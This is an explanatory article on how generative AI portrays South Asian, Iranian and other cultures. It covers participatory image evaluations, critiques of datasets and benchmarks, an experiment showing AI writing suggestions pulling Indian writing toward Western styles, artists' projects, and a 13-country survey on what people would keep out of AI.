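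The researchers recruited 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India to see how people judge pictures without a rating scale. Each participant first suggested prompts in a survey, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a particular mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and participants commented individually on whether the pictures were good representations. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then discussed the pictures and tried new prompts in four-hour workshops, one each in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and two online for India.

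### Five ways a picture can go wrong

Qadri and colleagues grouped the comments into five dimensions. No participant discussed a single picture in terms of all five, but the comments on a picture of Sinhalese New Year covered nearly all of them. The researchers use this picture as an example of poor coherence. The table extends that reading, and its entries for incorrectness and connotation are illustrations, not participants' comments.

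| Dimension | What people judge | The New Year picture |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether something with one real form, such as a landmark, looks right | Little to check, because a family celebration has no single correct form |
| Missingness | Whether expected features are absent | No symbol of the Sinhalese New Year |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to this group and not to a similar one | Tamil clothes at a Sinhalese celebration |
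| Coherence | Whether the parts belong together, given local customs and the period | Lanterns that looked Chinese, a mother who looked European, and what seemed to be a sari on a boy |
| Connotation | What the picture suggests beyond what it shows | The mother could suggest that an ideal family looks Western |

One participant gave this picture two out of five. On an ordinary rating form, that number would have been the whole result.

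The dimensions require different kinds of knowledge to assess. Anyone can check a picture of Colombo's Lotus Tower against a photograph, but it takes someone local to object, as a Pakistani participant did, that women go to the Press Club to protest and wouldn't wear jewellery there. Sometimes participants knew a picture was wrong but could only say that it had a certain "vibe", which is hard to turn into scoring criteria.

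### When people from one country disagree

One participant in the Pakistani workshop asked whether the group wanted AI to make their streets look very clean, without electricity poles. This participant did not always want a flattering picture, because it would be inaccurate. Another expected officials and ambassadors to prefer a whitewashed Pakistan, but wanted to keep the poles and the stray cats.

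They also disagreed about clothes. One woman defended pictures of women in traditional dress because that is what people see in a bazaar, although she said crop tops were more her own style. A man replied that every picture showed the same culture, and that one in four could show a modern woman.

A higher diversity score would not settle a dispute like this. Diversity also means different things in different places. A participant from Kashmir, where most people are Muslim, pointed out that showing Muslim women in hijabs might count as diversity in the West or the rest of India, but in Kashmir it shows the majority. She also wanted to see non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs.

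These disputes complicate the SCoFT result. Liu and colleagues noticed that their method tended to make pictures look more modern and treat this as a reduction in stereotypes. The man in the Pakistani workshop might agree, but the people who wanted stray cats might not.

The disputes also raise the question of who writes a benchmark's answers. A government office in the United Arab Emirates now ranks language models on how well they reflect Emirati culture, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gemini Named Most Culturally Aligned AI in UAE’s First-of-its-Kind Index*. A government may see its country's culture differently from its residents, though there is no evidence that this index favours a flattering picture.

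### What a dataset does to culture

In the 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, Qadri, Michael Madaio and Mary Gray make a related argument about training data. They compare datasets to maps, which are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for the place itself.

They argue first that labels impose one meaning where people still disagree. Hate speech detection systems have flagged "queer" even when gay people used it about themselves. Social media platforms have removed the Arabic word "shaheed", or martyr, although people also use it for someone who died of an illness.

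Categories that fit one society can also fail to fit another. Developers often use skin tone as a stand-in for race, but in many places skin tone isn't an important social marker. The novelist Adichie has written that in Nigeria she was Igbo and Roman Catholic, and had never thought of herself as Black until she moved to America.

Cultures also change, so a dataset starts going out of date as soon as someone collects it. In the workshops, one Pakistani participant thought a picture looked like the 1970s, and an Indian participant said that women in Punjab no longer cover their heads as her mother did.

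Their remedies mostly change how people make datasets. Annotators would discuss contested items in workshops instead of labelling them alone. They would include people who know the culture from experience as well as specialists such as archivists and museum curators. A dataset could also hold several accounts of one object, such as an Akan drum from West Africa, which can be a reminder of the slave trade or part of everyday social life. A system trained this way might answer a question about saris by asking which kind the user means.

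They also want records of who took the pictures, who labelled them and which uses the data is suited to. Such records would show how much of the data came from outsiders. According to a figure cited in *CuRe* (Rege, 2025), tourists took 47% of the images of under-represented countries in one large collection.

This is a good argument against assuming that a larger dataset is fairer, but a weaker one against collecting more data. Including several accounts of every object would require more data, and so would regular updates. CCUB already meets part of what Qadri and their co-authors ask for, because people with local experience chose the pictures and wrote the captions. But each picture has only one caption, and nobody debated what it should say.

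### The cost of thickness

Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that thick evaluation takes time and money and that its results do not generalise easily. They do not claim that their five dimensions apply outside the three countries. The sample was narrow even within those countries. Of the 22 participants in Sri Lanka and Pakistan, 14 were under 25, and older people might judge differently whether a picture of Pakistan looks out of date.

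The expense of workshops may be a smaller problem than deciding what to do with the results. Four workshops covered three countries, so at that rate the 135 national groups in the ViSAGe study would need 180. A large company could afford that occasionally, though probably not for every release. Developers can use a score to guide training directly, but they can't do the same with a transcript in which people disagree about electricity poles. Qadri and colleagues leave the question of how such findings should shape a model to future research.

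Specialists also disagree about what to do. In January 2025, Qadri and four others organised a seminar for 28 people at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Biega, Born and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* that some members of one working group thought only more data could capture the full range of cultures, while others wanted richer data, with more context and expertise behind it. The group agreed that evaluation needed to improve and that data wasn't the only thing to change. For example, a model could alert users to gaps in its data.

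Both benchmark builders and their critics raised doubts about measurement. Alice Oh, a computer scientist, helped create BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in 13 languages and 16 regions. She told the seminar that it is hard to decide on a correct answer because a Korean annotator may also draw on years spent in the United States. Emanuel Moss, a researcher at Intel, asked whether trying to benchmark culture might itself do harm.

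The SCoFT result gives some support to those who wanted richer data, since so few pictures made a difference. It doesn't refute the other side, because a few hundred pictures can't cover a country's festivals, regions and minorities. One project planned at the seminar was to combine qualitative and quantitative evaluation.

### The 2026 framework

Qadri has not rejected measurement altogether. A 2023 workshop paper listed by Google Research proposes better benchmarks, with prompts that communities help to write, and the 2025 study of cultural erasure counted themes and cities. Qadri also co-wrote *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) with 18 others. The paper, which Google Research lists as *Measuring Cultural Intelligence of AI Systems*, sets out a plan for testing and reports no model scores.

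Dev and colleagues divide cultural intelligence into three abilities. The first is noticing when culture matters, as it does for a question about breakfast but not one about the boiling point of water. The second is working out which culture is relevant, or asking if this is unclear. The third is giving a good answer, which requires accurate facts, a sense of the variety within a culture, and a suitable tone. For example, a casual "no worries" needs different wording in a formal Japanese email.

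Each ability has several indicators, each with its own prompts and scoring method. Some indicators check facts against a reference, while others rely on people's ratings or on an AI judge trained to imitate those ratings. Developers can give more weight to the indicators that matter for their product. The authors are wary of a single overall score and warn that users may take a high one as proof that a system is safe.

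They cite the 2025 paper and write that combining factual checks with human ratings can produce a "thick evaluation". This partly fits the paper, because Qadri and colleagues also wanted thin and thick methods used together, and because the framework tests for stereotypes and for variety within a country, which a quiz about landmarks would miss.

The 2025 paper and the 2026 framework differ in who sets the categories. The 2025 paper recommends that researchers create the measures together with the people depicted. For the 2026 framework, the researchers drew up a list of cultural topics from existing benchmarks and academic literature, expanded it with a language model, and refined it with feedback from some of the authors. Communities supply knowledge and rate answers later. The method doesn't require raters to talk to each other, although discussion was central to the workshops.

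Some of the framework's sample answers are themselves generalisations, so a model could score well on those questions by repeating them. The answer about Indian breakfasts contrasts parathas in the north with idli and dosa in the south, and leaves out the east and west. Another treats leaving food on the plate as polite throughout China, without allowing for variation among more than a billion people.

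Dev and colleagues recognise that people within a culture dispute its norms, and that rewarding a model for following the dominant ones could reinforce oppression. They suggest writing the norms down so that developers can override harmful ones. This makes the choice of which norms to override visible, but leaves it with the developers. The framework is a clear improvement on a quiz, but it is not a thick evaluation in the 2025 paper's sense.

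### Statistical bias and cultural harm

Part of the disagreement is about what needs fixing. Statistical bias is a gap between a model's output and a reference. For example, a model may score lower for Nigeria than for France, or its pictures may show a smaller share of women than the population has. Once people agree on the reference, they can measure the gap and try to close it. Cultural harm is damage to how a community is known, or to its power to describe itself. The two often, but not always, occur together.

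Suppose that nine in ten women in a Lahore bazaar wear traditional clothes, and that a model's pictures show the same proportion. The model then has no statistical bias in this respect. But if each picture shows one woman, about two thirds of users who ask for four pictures will see only traditional clothes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). For a viewer who already thinks of Pakistan as backward, those pictures may confirm the stereotype. Conversely, a large gap between a model's pictures and reality can be fairly harmless. For example, the chalets in the 2026 study of prompt rewriting probably did little harm to the reputation of the Swiss.

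Who controls a portrayal matters as well as what it shows. A company could improve its model's pictures of Kashmir by training on images of a more varied set of women, without consulting anyone there. Its benchmark score would go up, but Kashmiris would have no more say in how the model portrays them. The company would have to ask them whether the harm had also shrunk, and their answers might differ.

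## Harm to communities and artists, and whether inclusion would help them

In Qadri and colleagues' account, participants in the 2023 focus groups also described at least four kinds of harm that pictures like these might do to them.

Some of the harm comes from images that reinforce what outsiders already believe, as when someone abroad who thinks of India as poor sees another picture of a slum. An Indian participant said people she met on her travels often asked whether India was full of slums, as in *Slumdog Millionaire*. Two Pakistani participants blamed awkward moments abroad on media that reduce Muslim life to religious ritual. Participants feared that image models would make such ideas seem more normal and authentic.

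People can also mistake one nation for another. One Bangladeshi participant was taken for Indian throughout childhood. Models could add to this confusion. Generated pictures of the 1971 Bangladesh Liberation War, which created the country, showed men in turbans who looked to the same participant like Indian soldiers.

Another Bangladeshi participant worried that people who grow up abroad may lose the distinction between Bangladeshi and Indian culture if the pictures they see merge the two, since they are already less aware of the differences.

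The last harm is to how members of a culture see themselves. A Pakistani participant said that without better pictures in new media, "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". Qadri and colleagues treat this as a form of symbolic annihilation.

All of this is testimony, and Qadri and colleagues did not try to measure any of it. Participants had been asked about slums and called Indian, but they did not blame AI for that. The fears about the diaspora and self-image are predictions.

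### An experiment with writing suggestions

The closest thing to a measurement comes from a study of text, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), which recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Participants wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

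The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, and the rest to write without them. When a writer with suggestions paused, up to ten words appeared in grey, which the writer could accept by pressing Tab.

To compare the texts, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used these numbers to score how similar Indian and American texts on the same topic were, with 1 as the maximum. They also trained a simple program to predict each writer's country from the numbers.

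| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |
| Indians who chose Christmas as their festival | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
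| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The most striking result was for emails written with AI, where the program could barely tell the two groups apart. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of them. A request for leave contains no dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's group, which suggests that the AI changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the result, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

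These figures don't show which group's writing moved, so Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who used AI with Americans who didn't, and then the reverse. AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. AI suggestions made up 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', which could account for some of the difference. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they look.

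The model always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Three chose sushi, which nobody had chosen without AI, but the changes for Christmas and for public figures are so small that they could be due to chance. The loss of detail is easier to see in the examples. Without AI, one writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, and another explained how to cook biryani in the Malabar style. In the texts written with AI, Diwali was a time of "joyous celebrations" and biryani was a dish with rich flavours, although the Diwali text still mentioned lamps and fireworks.

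The paper also concludes that Americans gained more from the suggestions, but they gained more only per accepted suggestion. Overall, Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, and the difference was not statistically significant.

AI can therefore make people's writing more Western while they are using it. The experiment doesn't show whether it also changes how they think about Diwali, because nobody wrote again afterwards without the suggestions. Nobody used a model adapted to India either, so some of the effect may come from autocomplete making all writing more generic.

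### The kalamkari print

The 2023 participants also worried about people who make a living from traditional art. The models had failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, an Indian craft of painting or block-printing cloth by hand. Qadri and colleagues report that one Indian participant saw a danger in fixing this. The participant argued that the easier it is to find mass-produced versions of traditional art, the easier it becomes to "run roughshod over people's practices" and push the makers further into obscurity.

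Participants worried about attribution, commodification and the separation of an art from its traditional roots. For example, a shop could sell generated prints in the kalamkari style without paying or crediting anyone who practises the craft.

This makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. A test such as CUBE would count a bad kalamkari print as a gap to close, but for someone who prints kalamkari cloth, a model that does it well may be a bigger threat than one that does it badly. The study has no evidence on sales or incomes. Another Indian participant hoped AI would instead draw attention to otherwise overlooked folk art. That seems more likely if the images direct people to the makers, which image models don't normally do.

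### Iranian artists and their art world

Qadri next studied what artists could do with the existing tools. For *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) brought together three artists and three experts on the art of the Persian Gulf. All the work they describe is about Iran.

The project's design is based on the sociologist Howard Becker's argument that art comes from an "art world" rather than a lone genius. An art world includes the critics, curators, suppliers, administrators and audiences who shape what artists do. Asking only artists whether an AI tool is useful would miss how the rest of the art world will receive the work.

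Two of the artists were Iranian, and the third was a landscape scholar of Armenian descent, from a minority within Iran. The experts were an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator. At the first workshop, artists and experts developed ideas in pairs. The artists then experimented with tools such as Midjourney, DALL-E, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, keeping logs and consulting the experts. At a second workshop, the whole group discussed the results. The exchange lasted eight weeks, according to *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (2025), a later paper by Qadri, Mirowski and Denton.

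One artist wanted to picture an Iranian woman but found existing collections too limited, so the artist trained three models. The first used Instagram photos of Iranian women today, the second used old photographs from an archive about women under the Qajar dynasty, which ruled until 1925, and the third used traditional Iranian paintings. The artist then passed images between the three models to create a single character. The artist and the curator discussed how Instagram favours people who fit certain norms, and the Qajar photographs were partly a way to balance that.

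Another artist put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" onto pictures of historical carpets and ceramics. The idea came from the different accounts a curator and an art historian had given of what it means to be Persian. The curator had described the West's view, which is based on artifacts from a particular period, while the art historian had talked about everyday life and resistance.

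The pictures looked good, and the slogans seemed to be woven into the carpets, but the lettering was "gibberish", so the slogans were unreadable. It reminded the curator of 19th-century Orientalist painters, who filled in the carpets in their pictures with squiggles. Image models were generally bad at text at the time, so the fault was not specific to Iranian subjects, but false writing had an unfortunate history in pictures of them. The artist considered using it deliberately to subvert that history.

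The 2025 paper calls such workarounds "hacks", and Mirowski and Qadri hope that following artists' work in this way will show developers what is missing from their tools. The project shows what skilled people can do, but these artists were unusually well equipped. They already had experience with digital tools and had exhibited at places such as the Venice Biennale and the Centre Pompidou. Few kalamkari printers could be expected to do the work of building three models to get one satisfactory picture of a woman.

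### Include, control or refuse

The artists and experts disagreed about who should be able to use cultural data. The artist with the three models imagined a shared library like Wikipedia, where anyone could add what was missing or correct mistakes. The art historian was uncomfortable with the idea that technology should know everything about Iran, and thought the country might be entitled to some secrets. The historian and another artist discussed archives that only certain people could use, and whose contents would never leave the archive.

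The South Asian participants had divided along similar lines a year earlier, and one went further and considered staying out altogether.

The case for including more cultures is that people everywhere already use these models and should get equally good results. An Indian participant asked whether a machine that recognises Picasso's style could also recognise Warli painting, an Indian folk art. Staying out also has a drawback, because models will keep producing pictures of India from whatever outsiders have uploaded. Some artists are trying to fill the gaps themselves. *Why technology needs artists* (Andrews and Hawcroft, 2025) includes Harshit Agrawal, who retrains generative AI on the Indian dance rituals Kathakali and Theyyam, and Linda Dounia Rebeiz, who draws attention to the lack of West African plants and animals in AI datasets.

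Other people would accept inclusion only if the community controls it. A Pakistani participant asked why communities couldn't build "a more authentic world" themselves. An Indian participant said that representation has to come from places that have never had the resources to tell their own stories. Without community control, as the Iranian art historian feared, the data could serve the institutions that marginalised those people. The SCoFT experiment makes such control look more practical, since a few hundred pictures were enough to change a model. *AIAI* describes a project in which Indigenous artists and researchers are designing a better image model with data security and energy use in mind.

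It is difficult to decide who speaks for the community because, as Qadri and colleagues point out, communities have their own hierarchies. An Indian archive run by upper-caste curators, for example, might represent Dalits no better than the image models did.

A Pakistani participant wondered whether "it's better to just opt out", because there is so much existing media that AI could never be representative. SCoFT partly answers this for a small specialised model, but not for a general one trained on billions of images. Better pictures would not answer another objection, that developers take what people made for one another and turn it into a product. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, found a similar conflict between art as a practice built on relationships and art as a commodity for extracting profit. It rejects the idea that these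 artists simply misunderstand the technology.

Refusal works best for things that are not yet online. A textile artist can keep a new pattern private, but can do little about photographs of old ones that developers have already collected.

Qadri's recommendations fall between inclusion and community control. In 2023, Qadri and colleagues wanted communities to help plan the research, analyse the results and decide on remedies, so that they could tell their own stories "within and through AI". They admitted that their study fell short of this. They also warned that adding new people to an unfair system does not transform it, and that technology can do harm in the name of cultural inclusion. They reported the case for opting out but did not recommend a way for communities to do so. When they later proposed that annotators discuss contested labels, they also assumed that someone would build the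 dataset.

### What people in 13 countries would keep out of AI

Small groups can't show how common these views are. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025, and asked whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. All the authors work at Google, but they do not include Qadri.

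| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| France | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% |
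| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

No country had a majority in favour of keeping some areas off limits to AI, although Van Liemt and colleagues see a global consensus for it. More people answered "yes" than "no" in only four countries, including Cameroon, where just 56 people took part. Still, a large minority said "yes", and Italy's score suggests that the wish to keep things out of AI isn't limited to formerly colonised countries.

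In every country, people mentioned religion and tradition when they explained what they would exclude. Nigerian answers included prayers, and Cameroonian ones included ancestral libations. Others named historical traumas, such as slavery in the United States. Some people objected only to how a subject might be portrayed. One Brazilian opposed showing samba or Carnival in a commercial way and out of context, and an Indian respondent wanted to exclude stereotypes of the country.

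Respondents also chose the three social identities that mattered most to their culture from a list of 19. Religion or tradition was chosen most often, by 48%. Of the 2,729 people who chose it, 66% also considered it sensitive for AI to depict. Religion stands out mainly because so many people chose it, since the rate was almost the same for caste, at 65% of the 215 people who chose that.

The samples are less representative than their size suggests, because the survey was online and the age breakdown for Nigeria lists nobody over 34. The questions also covered aspects of a culture, not whether the whole culture should be in a model. Someone might want AI to leave prayers alone but draw the local food correctly, so inclusion, control and refusal could each suit different parts of the same culture.

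Van Liemt and colleagues suggest that models refuse to depict the most sacred things, such as certain prayers and images of the divine, and depict other religious objects only if they can do so accurately. Religious communities would help define what counts as sacred. The researchers also propose adjusting refusals to the user's location. This could impose a national majority's preferences on minorities, and the researchers recognise that national averages can hide such groups.

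Refusals would also create gaps. A model that never showed prayer would leave out part of many people's lives, and Qadri's 2025 paper treats omission as a form of erasure. But the Nigerians who named prayers were asking for that omission, while others in Nigeria may want prayer shown.
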